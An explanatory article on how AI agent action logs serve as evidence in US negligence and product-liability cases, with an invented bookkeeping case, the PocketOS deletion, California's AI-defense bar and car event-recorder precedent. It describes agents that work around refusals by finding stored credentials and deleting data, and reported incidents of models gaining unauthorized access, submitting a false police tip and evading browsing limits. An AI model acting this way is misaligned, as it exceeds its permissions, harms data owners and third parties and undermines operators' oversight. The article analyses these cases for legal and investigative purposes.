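# AI agent action logs as evidence in liability disputes

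## What is an agent action log, and how does a record become evidence?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes answers. Agents rebook flights, cancel subscriptions, send email and write code. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that some agents wait for a person to confirm each action while others act on their own once set up, and that a single job may take one step or several hundred.

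While an agent works, the software around it usually writes an action log, a time-stamped record of the agent's instructions, tool calls, results and approvals. A tool call is a single request from the agent to outside software, for example to delete a file or send a payment. Many logs also contain a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the reasoning trace, tool calls and results.

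Engineers design these records for finding bugs and tracking costs. The records become potential evidence when an agent causes a loss and the person who suffered it sues. By then, the engineers' design choices have already settled much of what the log can prove. *When the agent becomes a witness* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), a teaching exercise for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, includes a model essay that describes these choices. The software may log a tool call with its details or only the fact of the call. It may keep entries for 30 days or 400, store every request or one in a hundred, and name the exact model version or just the service. Each choice can be sensible engineering, but each also makes some later question impossible to answer from the log.

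### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The agent software combines the user's instruction with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The model can't access the folder itself, so the agent software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call.

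Each pass through the loop leaves traces. In Codex, a tool call and its result carry the same identifier, so a reader can match them months later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a similar loop that emits a message at every stage: session details at the start, then each model output and tool result, and at the end the final text with its cost and a session number. The deployer, meaning the business or person that puts the agent to work, decides which tool calls run automatically, which wait for a human and which the software blocks. When the software blocks a call, the model gets a rejection message and typically tries another approach. A lawyer would want to see that sequence, but it appears only in a log that keeps failed attempts.

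On each pass of the loop, the software resends the whole conversation history to the model, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for its Copilot agent. When the history of a long run grows longer than the model can take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A transcript can therefore contain an instruction that was no longer in the model's input when it acted.

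Reasoning traces are even less complete. Codex receives a short summary of the model's reasoning and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found the same pattern when they analyzed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, which for the leading models is often a summary.

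### An invented case: the deleted accounts

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm uses an agent to tidy its clients' accounts. One developer trained the model and built the agent, and a separate hosting company runs the server that stores the clients' records. An employee tells the agent to remove duplicate invoices from the account of a client, a building contractor. The agent finds a stored credential (a saved login) and deletes all the contractor's records. The contractor spends $400,000 rebuilding its books and paying penalties for late filings. The log of the run has seven entries.

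| Entry | Time | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Permissions | The agent may read the firm's shared folder and edit invoices. Any deletion needs a human's approval. |
| 2 | 09:00:15 | Instruction | Employee M. Jones: "Remove the duplicate invoices from the contractor's account." |
| 3 | 09:00:31 | Reasoning trace | "The invoice tool refused the change. The archive looks like a second copy of the same invoices. Look for a login that works there." |
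| 4 | 09:00:38 | File listing | The agent lists the shared folder. The result includes a file holding an administrator login for the contractor's records. |
| 5 | 09:01:10 | Human approval | M. Jones clicked "Approve". |
| 6 | 09:01:12 | Delete call | Request to the hosting company's server, under the administrator login: delete the contractor's records, all years. |
| 7 | 09:01:13 | Server reply | Success. 48,212 records deleted. |

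This log is better than many, but it still has gaps. Entry 3 mentions a refusal, but no entry records the refused call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that errors, retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents are often missing from agent records or only weakly represented there. Entry 5 gives a name and a time, but not the wording of the box Jones clicked or when it appeared. Nobody can tell from the log whether Jones agreed to delete three invoices or the whole archive, or whether Jones read the box.

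Nian and colleagues prove a small result that applies to entry 5. Suppose a rule, such as "the approval must cover the deletion", depends on a certain field. If no relevant entry contains that field, the log cannot show whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it records, so more entries of the same design would not help the bookkeeping firm.

Something close to the invented case happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent called Cursor ran into a login mismatch during a routine task, searched unrelated files, found an access token and used it to delete the company's live database. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. Crane, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*,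 says the company didn't know the token could also delete data and got no warning from Railway, the hosting company that issued it. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The incident involved four companies: PocketOS, Railway, the maker of Cursor, and Anthropic, whose model Cursor was running.

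### Who holds the records

The records of an agent's run sit in layers, usually with a different holder for each.

The model's provider sees every prompt and output that passes through its servers and may be the only party able to read the full reasoning trace, but it tends not to keep them long. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of late 2026 the company keeps no conversation content by default from businesses that build on its models, except for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, where it requires 30 days' retention. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and it may keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them. If the deployer reaches a model through a cloud company such as Amazon,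 the cloud company may hold the data instead.

The agent software writes its own files wherever it runs, which may be an employee's laptop. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code stores transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default, and the user can change that period. OpenClaw keeps transcripts that pair each tool call with its result. These stay on disk, and deleting one only renames it. OpenClaw also records the same tool calls separately in runtime logs. Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. The software deletes log files older than 24 hours, so this comparison is usually impossible after about a day.

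The deployer also has its own records: the permission settings, the list of who had which account, staff messages about the job, and any logs exported from its suppliers. It may not have the supplier logs if nobody set up the export. OpenAI offers large customers a feed of compliance logs that lasts 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer record has to keep downloading them. Anthropic keeps the activity feed in its equivalent service for six years.

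Finally, the outside systems that the agent uses keep logs for their own purposes. In the invented case, the hosting company's server would have recorded which account logged in, when, and what it deleted. Neither the agent nor the firm wrote this log, so it provides an independent check on entries 6 and 7. It doesn't include the instruction or the approval, and the outside company decides how long to keep it.

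*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers, at least for an initial period and longer if an incident needs investigating. It also recommends keeping details that a log may lack, such as the state of the outside system before and after the agent used it, and notes that users hold some of the information an investigator needs, such as the permissions they granted. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles for managing agents and describe responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

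The contractor, who lost the $400,000, holds none of these records. If the contractor's lawyer first writes to the firm six weeks after the deletion, default settings may already have erased several of the copies.

### The legal claims the log would have to support

Frankfurt Kurnit lists several legal theories a court might use to assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions, including contract law and agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf. The two most relevant here come from tort, the law of civil wrongs.

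Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The contractor might say that the bookkeeping firm was careless to leave an administrator login in a folder the agent could read. Under product liability, those who make or sell a defective product are liable for the harm it causes, often without proof that they were careless. The defect may be in the design or manufacture, or it may be a failure to warn. The contractor might say that the developer should never have built an agent that goes looking for logins after a refusal.

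Under either theory the contractor must prove causation: that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness or the defect, and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to count. Comparative fault is the rule by which a court divides a loss among the people who contributed to it, including the person who is suing. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the developer, and 10% on the contractor for keeping no backup. The contractor then recovers $360,000. (In many US states a plaintiff whose own share reaches about half recovers nothing. Many US courts also restrict tort claims for purely financial losses, so a real contractor would plead breach of contract against the firm as well.)

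### Four steps from record to evidence

A record can influence a verdict only if someone preserves it, the party who needs it obtains it, a judge admits it, and a judge or jury gives it weight.

In the United States, a party generally has a duty to preserve relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Before then, a company may usually let its records expire on schedule unless a law requires it to keep them. Losing or destroying evidence after the duty begins is called spoliation, and a court can penalize it. Saving the log entries may not be enough, because the links between them matter too. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents had justified their payments by citing inputs under short labels such as "in-3". Two AI models acting as investigators were given the files, sometimes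 with the table that matched labels to documents and sometimes without it. In 28 cases an answer depended on the missing table, and one of the models named a source anyway in 26 of them. It was right 22 times, but those answers were still guesses because nothing in the file supported them. An expert witness who offered one would have trouble under cross-examination.

The contractor would obtain the log through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The contractor would ask the firm for its settings and transcripts and the developer for whatever its servers kept, and would subpoena the hosting company if it is not a party to the case. This step fails if the firm replies that its supplier has the logs and the supplier replies that the firm controlled them. A careful request also covers how the log was designed. The essay in the ComplexDiscovery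 exercise argues, after questioning, that a log is a designed object and discovery has to reach the design. This is a more modest claim than its opening one, that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defense. For entry 5, the contractor would need to ask for the code that produced the approval box.

A judge decides whether to admit the log, which means letting the jury see it. The contractor must authenticate the log by showing that it is what the contractor claims it is. The judge may also have to consider hearsay, a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. Entry 2 contains a person's words, while the hosting company's server generated entry 7 with no human involved, so the two may call for different arguments. A log that anyone at the firm could have edited is easier to challenge as inauthentic. A tamper-evident log, built so that a reader can detect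 later changes, would weaken that challenge, but Nian and colleagues found such protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

An admitted log is still only one piece of evidence. In an ordinary civil case, the contractor has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and some log entries support that account more strongly than others. Yun and colleagues write that a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, while an explanation records only what the agent said. Entries 6 and 7 are therefore strong evidence of the deletion, while entry 3 is much weaker evidence of the reason for it. Labels in a log can also mislead. When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent's transcript can show the task as a message from a user, though no person typed it.

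An expert also cannot reliably find out what an agent did by running it again. Gruber and Hilgert held fixed everything they could control and still got different traces from the same request. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. An expert who repeats Jones's instruction in front of a jury may see the agent remove three duplicate invoices and stop, even if it acted differently the first time.

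## What could a log prove about fault, defect and cause?

The contractor in the invented case now has to use seven log entries to support a legal claim. Most of the entries are relevant to more than one legal question, and every question also requires evidence from other sources.

| Legal question | Entries that bear on it | Evidence that must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bookkeeping firm take reasonable care? | 1, 2, 4, 5 | What similar firms do with stored logins |
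| Was the agent's design defective? | 1, 3, 5, 6 | A workable safer design and its cost |
| Did the developer fail to warn? | 3, 5 | The manual, the sales material, the wording of the approval box |
| Would the loss have happened anyway? | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Whether the delete call had to wait for approval; backups |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | 3, 4 | Earlier incidents and who knew of them |
| How should the court divide the blame? | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Contracts, staff training, the contractor's own backups |

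### Reasonable care and the approval click

Negligence law compares what a defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. The log helps show what the defendant did. Entry 1 shows that the firm let the agent read its whole shared folder, and entry 4 shows that an administrator login was stored there. But entry 1 also helps the firm, because it contains a rule that any deletion needs a human's approval. The firm would argue that this rule was a precaution and that it relied on the agent software to enforce it. Entry 2 helps the firm too, since Jones asked only for duplicate invoices to be deleted.

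US judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* to decide whether omitting a precaution was careless. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost the firm $200 of staff time to move the login somewhere safe, and a misuse would cost about $400,000. The firm was careless if the chance of misuse was 1%, which makes the expected loss $4,000, but not if the chance was 1 in 10,000, which makes it $40. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they have to weigh the same things. They can estimate L fairly well from the log and the repair bills, but they can learn almost nothing about P from the record of a single run.

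Both sides would argue over entry 5, the approval. The developer would point out that a named employee clicked "Approve" two seconds before the deletion, as the firm's own rule required. The contractor would want to know what text the box displayed. If it was "Allow the agent to continue?", the click is evidence that the design collected consent without telling the user what it was for.

The agent found the login at 09:00:38, so a box about deleting the archive with that login probably appeared after that, which would have left Jones at most 32 seconds to read it. If the box appeared earlier, it probably concerned the invoices, in which case the click authorized nothing in entry 6. A record of when the box opened would show which of these happened.

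Older logs could also help either side. Suppose they show that Jones approved 600 requests in a month, most of them within a second, and never refused one. The developer would call that carelessness. The contractor would reply that anyone who designs a product with 600 approval boxes a month should expect people to stop reading them.

### Defective design and missing warnings

In many US states, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design has to show a reasonable alternative, meaning a change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. California is friendlier to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), its courts also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. (Courts have disagreed about whether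 software counts as a product at all, so the developer would probably contest that first.)

The log can show where a different design would have prevented the accident. The agent could have gone back to Jones after the refusal in entry 3. The agent software could have checked the request in entry 6 against what Jones had approved before sending it. Entry 3 is also slight evidence that such controls are feasible, because it records the invoice tool refusing a change.

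The log can't show how much the extra check would have cost, or how many ordinary jobs it would have interrupted. Agents meet refusals all the time, many of them trivial (a locked file, an expired session), and customers buy agents partly because they find another way. An agent that stopped at every refusal would be safer but much less useful, so the developer has a decent argument against the check. The single run in the contractor's case can't settle that argument, but an expert could test it on a large sample of runs by counting how often a workaround was harmless and how often it broke a rule.

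A failure-to-warn claim depends even more on material outside the log. The contractor would argue that the developer should have told customers that a blocked agent may look for other logins. Entry 3 shows the danger, but any warning would be in a manual, a setup screen or the approval box. The contractor would also have to show that a warning would have changed something, for example that the firm would have moved the login. The developer would answer that a business shouldn't need to be told to keep administrator logins out of shared folders.

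### Cause and foreseeability

Factual cause is fairly easy to prove against the firm. Entries 6 and 7 show that a request under the administrator login deleted the records, and the agent could not have sent that request if the login had not been in the folder.

It is harder to tell whether Jones's click caused the deletion. The request went to the hosting company's server, which accepted the login and deleted the records a second later. If the agent software would have sent the request without any approval, the click didn't cause the deletion, however careless it was. The log shows that entry 5 came before entry 6, but not that entry 6 depended on it. The code would show whether a delete call has to wait for approval. Running the agent again would be a poor substitute for checking the code, because Gruber and Hilgert's results varied so much from one run to the next.

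The size of the loss isn't in the log either. Entry 7 shows 48,212 deleted records, but if the hosting company could restore them the next morning, the contractor's loss would be one day's disruption rather than $400,000.

Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated, though the exact sequence of events generally doesn't have to be predictable. The firm would argue that nobody expects bookkeeping software to search for passwords. The contractor would argue that people avoid leaving logins exposed because they might be misused. Both would use entry 3 as evidence. The agent's reasoning looks bizarre to a bookkeeper, but a developer that had seen its agents work around refusals before would find it familiar.

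### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, neither the developer nor the firm can argue in its defense that the agent caused the harm on its own. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section began as AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

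The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains the bill mainly by citing AI that had coaxed children into self-harm. But the bill's text covers machine-based systems that vary in their autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that deletes records easily fits that description. Because the section covers those who "used" AI, it applies to the bookkeeping firm as well as the developer.

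The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because the statute still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, contained the prohibition but didn't list these defenses. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records further amendments on September 2, 2025.

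The contractor still has to prove carelessness or a defect, a causal link and a loss, because the statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Without the statute, the developer could have tried to argue that the agent's decision to look for a login was an independent event that broke the link between the developer's conduct and the loss. In California, the developer now has to point to something a person or company did, or to something it could not have foreseen. It could point to the login in the folder, the click, or the server that accepted a mass deletion without requiring confirmation.

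Someone has to prove each of those facts, and most of them are in a log. With the easy defense gone, a defendant can use good records to show that someone else was at fault, but may have little defense without them. The statute therefore makes logs more valuable to defendants as well as to plaintiffs.

The line between the barred argument and the permitted ones is unclear, though. Suppose the developer offers entry 3 to show that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behavior. The statute allows evidence about foreseeability, but the jury may take the entry to mean "the AI did it". Courts will have to decide where to draw the line, and one workable option might be to let the developer say "we tested 10,000 refusals and never saw this" but not "the agent made its own choice".

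A jury dividing fault presumably can't assign a percentage to an AI agent, because the agent is not a person or entity in the usual legal sense. Any share people might instinctively assign to the agent has to go to the developer, the firm, the hosting company or the contractor.

### PocketOS: one deletion, several possible defendants

The PocketOS deletion is an example of this problem. Cursor is based in San Francisco, so a suit over the deletion could well involve California law. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account from a little over a day after the event. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. Its one request to Railway deleted a whole storage volume, including both the live database and the backups. At that point the newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months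 old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Crane's complaint against Railway is mostly about design. The server deleted a live volume without requiring confirmation, access tokens could not be restricted to one kind of operation, and the backups sat in the same volume as the data they were supposed to protect. The record of the request would be unusually strong evidence of the missing confirmation step, because if one request went in and the volume disappeared, the server did not require a second step.

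Crane adds that Railway's users had been asking for restricted tokens for years. That shows Railway had notice of the problem, but it doesn't show what a fix would have cost. Crane also says that the day before the deletion, Railway advertised a service for connecting AI agents to its platform, which bears on foreseeability. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's view that PocketOS was using the platform the way Railway encouraged.

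Crane also quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive, who wrote that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and "We have evals for this", meaning tests. A plaintiff would use the reply to argue that Railway had anticipated this sort of accident, while Railway would use it to argue that it had taken care. Railway could answer a claim that it failed to warn users by citing its documentation, which said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane objects that the sentence was buried.

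The case against Cursor would start with its promises. Crane quotes documentation that advertised "Destructive Guardrails" able to stop tool calls that could damage a live system. Crane also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. The acknowledgment looks like evidence that Cursor knew of a defect, but Crane doesn't say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode that day, so Cursor would argue that the bug was irrelevant.

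Crane put more weight on the agent's written explanation, which the post calls a confession. In it, the agent quoted a standing rule against destructive git commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asks for them. The agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to Crane's question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule is more useful because a court could check it against the instructions the agent had at the time. But deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so Cursor could argue that the rule didn't cover it, and Crane could reply that any sensible reading did.

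Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would have to say what was wrong with the model itself, rather than with the software and permissions around it.

PocketOS would also have to explain why it kept the token in a file that the agent could read and why it had no recent backup outside Railway. It would answer that it did not know the token could delete anything. The rental companies could sue PocketOS for their lost bookings, and PocketOS would then try to recover the money from its suppliers. It could end up defending its own conduct in one lawsuit and using the same log against Railway in the next.

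Railway recovered the data, so there may not be much money at stake. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the disruption at 30 hours, and PocketOS also had to rebuild bookings by hand. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. A lawyer would probably read the contracts before the logs, because software suppliers often cap their liability to customers.

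### Does a company know what is in its unread logs?

Logs of runs before the accident can show what the company already knew. If a developer knew that its agents sometimes searched for login credentials, the harm was easier to foresee and the failure to warn is harder to excuse. These logs also supply P, the probability of harm, which the log of a single run could not. If the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it, a plaintiff may be able to claim punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation for the loss.

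Knowledge is simple to prove when an employee read the log and wrote an email about it, but harder when nobody read it. Suppose the developer's servers hold two million transcripts from the month before the contractor's loss, and in 40 of them the agent searched for a login after a refusal. The law deals with such cases through constructive knowledge, which means treating people as knowing what they would have found out by taking reasonable care.

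Courts have applied versions of this rule to shops. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on a puddle of milk and could not prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if the shop had not inspected the floor within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for the shop to find it. An agent's log removes part of that difficulty because every entry has a date. If the first of the 40 transcripts was from 27 days before the contractor's loss, the developer had 27 days to find it. The court would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have looked.

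The volume of logs is a weaker excuse for failing to review them than it used to be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while collecting files to share with the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts and found a fourth case, which dated from January.

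Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as severe. Anthropic published the result on September 9.

This could help a plaintiff considerably. The record of the January incident existed for about seven months before anyone identified it, but once Anthropic decided to look properly, it went through 481 million transcripts in weeks. In Hand's terms, AI that can read logs has lowered B, the burden of taking the precaution.

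A defendant could reply that by August Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and that searching for web addresses is much easier than searching for a problem nobody has thought of yet. The first scan also shows that a company can make a real effort and still miss something, so if the test is reasonable care, a failed search isn't necessarily careless.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a smaller case with clearer dates. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81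 days later. The tip had never reached the police, who then found it in the site's own records, marked as spam.

Each side had a record of the same event, though the police department didn't know about its copy until Anthropic called. Nobody appears to have suffered a loss that would support a negligence claim. But if the site had forwarded the tip and detectives had spent September questioning an innocent person, that person's lawyer would ask when someone at Anthropic first read the transcript, because the company had actual knowledge from that day. For the period before that, the lawyer would have to argue that a company that sends a model to random live websites should promptly check what the model submitted. That argument seems strong, since the company chose the task and held the transcript.

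Two days after the call to the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four groups of incidents, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

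Entry 3 in the invented case shows exactly this kind of persistence. A developer that had published such a report would find it very hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen entry 3. But using public warnings this way may make companies slower to publish them. If the loss came before the report, the plaintiff would have to rely on the unread transcripts instead.

There are good reasons not to treat a company as knowing everything it stores. Business customers often pay for a promise that the provider won't read their data. Treating stored data as known would also put a developer that keeps full logs in a worse position than one that deletes them overnight. The better view is probably that storage alone proves little about what a company knew, and that the duty to look grows with the danger and with any earlier sign of trouble. The developer with 40 unread transcripts would then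 be in a much weaker position if a customer had already complained about a stolen login than if nobody had. The lawsuits over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, may give courts an early chance to consider this question.

### What reasonable care required

Even a complete log can't settle what someone should have known. Suppose the contractor had the full text of the approval box, the time it opened and the code behind it. The jury would know what Jones saw and did, but would still have to decide whether a small bookkeeping firm in 2026 should have known to keep administrator logins away from its agent.

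A company's own rules, such as the permission rule in entry 1, are usually some evidence of what care requires. They don't settle the question, because a firm can break a rule that was stricter than the law or follow one that was too lax. Industry practice isn't decisive either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working receivers at the time, but the owner was still liable. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, held that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. Agents are new enough that both sides would struggle to prove a settled practice.

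US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. Fortune reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make further misbehavior less likely. If a developer being sued had made a similar change after the accident, the plaintiff could typically use it only for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer denied it.

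That leaves expert witnesses, and they would disagree. Crane lists what a hosting company should offer before it invites agents to use its service, including tokens limited to particular operations and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone. Crane calls the lack of such a step "indefensible in 2026". An expert for PocketOS might well agree, but would need evidence of what other hosting companies were doing that April and what the step would have cost Railway. Railway's expert could accept every line of the log and still say that a customer is responsible for where it keeps a valid token.

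## How did courts and lawmakers treat event data recorders in cars?

US courts have been ruling on data from event data recorders (EDRs) for more than twenty years. An EDR is a device in a car that automatically stores seconds of data around a crash. Like agent action logs, EDRs began as engineering tools, which manufacturers used to check that air bags deployed when they should. Lawyers arguing over agent logs will probably cite the EDR cases, so it matters how similar the two are.

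### What the recorder stores

An EDR is usually part of the module that controls the air bags. While the car is running, the module holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and keeps overwriting them. In a crash, it copies those seconds to permanent memory, and it has reserve power in case the battery fails.

Williams, a Nashville police lieutenant, gives the legal definition of the trigger in *Vehicle Data Forensics and Legal Considerations*: either the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or a restraint that works only once, such as an air bag, deploys. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles* (2014), nobody can erase or alter the record if an air bag deploys. Otherwise, the record disappears after the driver has started the car another 250 times, which takes about 60 days on average.

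The record includes the car's speed, the accelerator position, whether the driver braked and wore a seat belt, and the total change in velocity during the crash. It contains no sound or video. To read it, an investigator connects a cable to the module or the car's diagnostic port and copies the data, which leaves the original intact.

Williams describes a case in which a Ford Explorer hit a Jeep from behind and killed its driver. The Ford's EDR showed 101.2 mph 1.5 seconds before the crash and 91.3 mph at impact. Police also recovered GPS data from the car's entertainment system, which gave speeds of 103.8 and 94.9 mph near the same place. The two sets of figures agree to within 4 mph, which makes them stronger evidence together than either is alone. The Ford's driver pleaded guilty to vehicular homicide.

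### The US technical rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, standardized event data recorders in 2006 with a rule called 49 CFR Part 563. The rule applies only to light vehicles in which the manufacturer chooses to install a recorder. The recorder must store 15 fields in a set format and to a set accuracy, and the data must survive crash tests. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale.

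In 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring EDRs, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every manufacturer was already installing them. It estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a recorder that complies with Part 563.

The original rule required five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings a second. Congress ordered a study of whether that was enough, and researchers at Virginia Tech found that five seconds missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore extended the period to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which will increase the readings for each field from 11 to 201. The change covers speed, accelerator and brake, plus four other fields, such as steering, if the recorder stores them.

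No manufacturer has to comply yet. The deadline was September 1, 2027, but the industry petitioned for more time, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that deadline with a gradual schedule. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 1, 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

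NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. The industry's main trade group warned that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off if they couldn't redesign them in time. NHTSA dismissed that concern in 2024 but cited it as a reason for the delay in 2026. When records are voluntary, a company can escape a stricter standard by recording nothing. A regulator that set a standard for agent logs without requiring companies to keep them would have the same problem.

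The amendments did not require data from driver-assistance systems. Several groups had asked NHTSA to include it, but NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of the rulemaking. Some manufacturers record such data voluntarily. In other cars, the EDR may show that the brakes came on but not whether a person or the software applied them.

### How courts came to admit the data

Later courts cited *Bachman v. General Motors*, a product-liability suit. In November 1996 Danielle Bachman crashed a nine-day-old Chevrolet Cavalier into a van and was permanently disabled. She claimed that the air bag had deployed for no reason and caused the crash. Her claim was quite plausible because General Motors (GM) had already received about 24 complaints of air bags deploying without a crash in this and similar models. It had received about 200 by August 1998, when it recalled the cars.

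GM wanted the jury to see the EDR data, and Bachman tried to keep it out. The recorder had stored one event, in which the car's velocity changed by 16.2 mph. The air bag was designed to deploy when the change exceeded 14 mph. In the accidental deployments GM had investigated, the change was one to three mph. An engineer who had helped design the device testified that an early deployment would have left a second record. The jury found for GM and the other defendants, and answered "no" when asked whether the air bag had deployed inadvertently.

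In *Bachman v. General Motors Corporation* (2002), Bachman argued on appeal that the data was proprietary, that outsiders couldn't test it and that manufacturers had no uniform way of recording it. The Appellate Court of Illinois rejected all three points. It held that any competent engineer could interpret the data with a calculator and the documents GM had produced in discovery. It also held that general acceptance of the method among experts didn't depend on whether GM kept the device's workings secret from competitors or followed a uniform standard.

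Bachman had a better argument, that the record came from the module Bachman said was defective. GM answered that deploying the air bag and recording data were separate functions. The module's software sometimes misclassified a knock under the floor as a crash and deployed the air bag, but it recorded the small size of the knock correctly. The trial judge also relied on tests that compared the recorder's figures with those from independent instruments. GM's answer seems convincing because the earlier records had counted against GM by showing air bags deploying when they shouldn't have, and GM had used those records to find the fault.

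The other leading cases were criminal prosecutions. In Florida's *Matos v. State* (2005), the EDR recorded the defendant's car traveling at 114 mph four seconds before a fatal crash and at 103 mph within the last second. The defendant appealed two manslaughter convictions, arguing that the relevant experts did not generally accept such data. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the court cited *Bachman* and held that recording and downloading the data was not a novel method. The prosecution also relied on expert testimony that the position of the speedometer needle after the crash implied a speed of at least 80 mph at impact.

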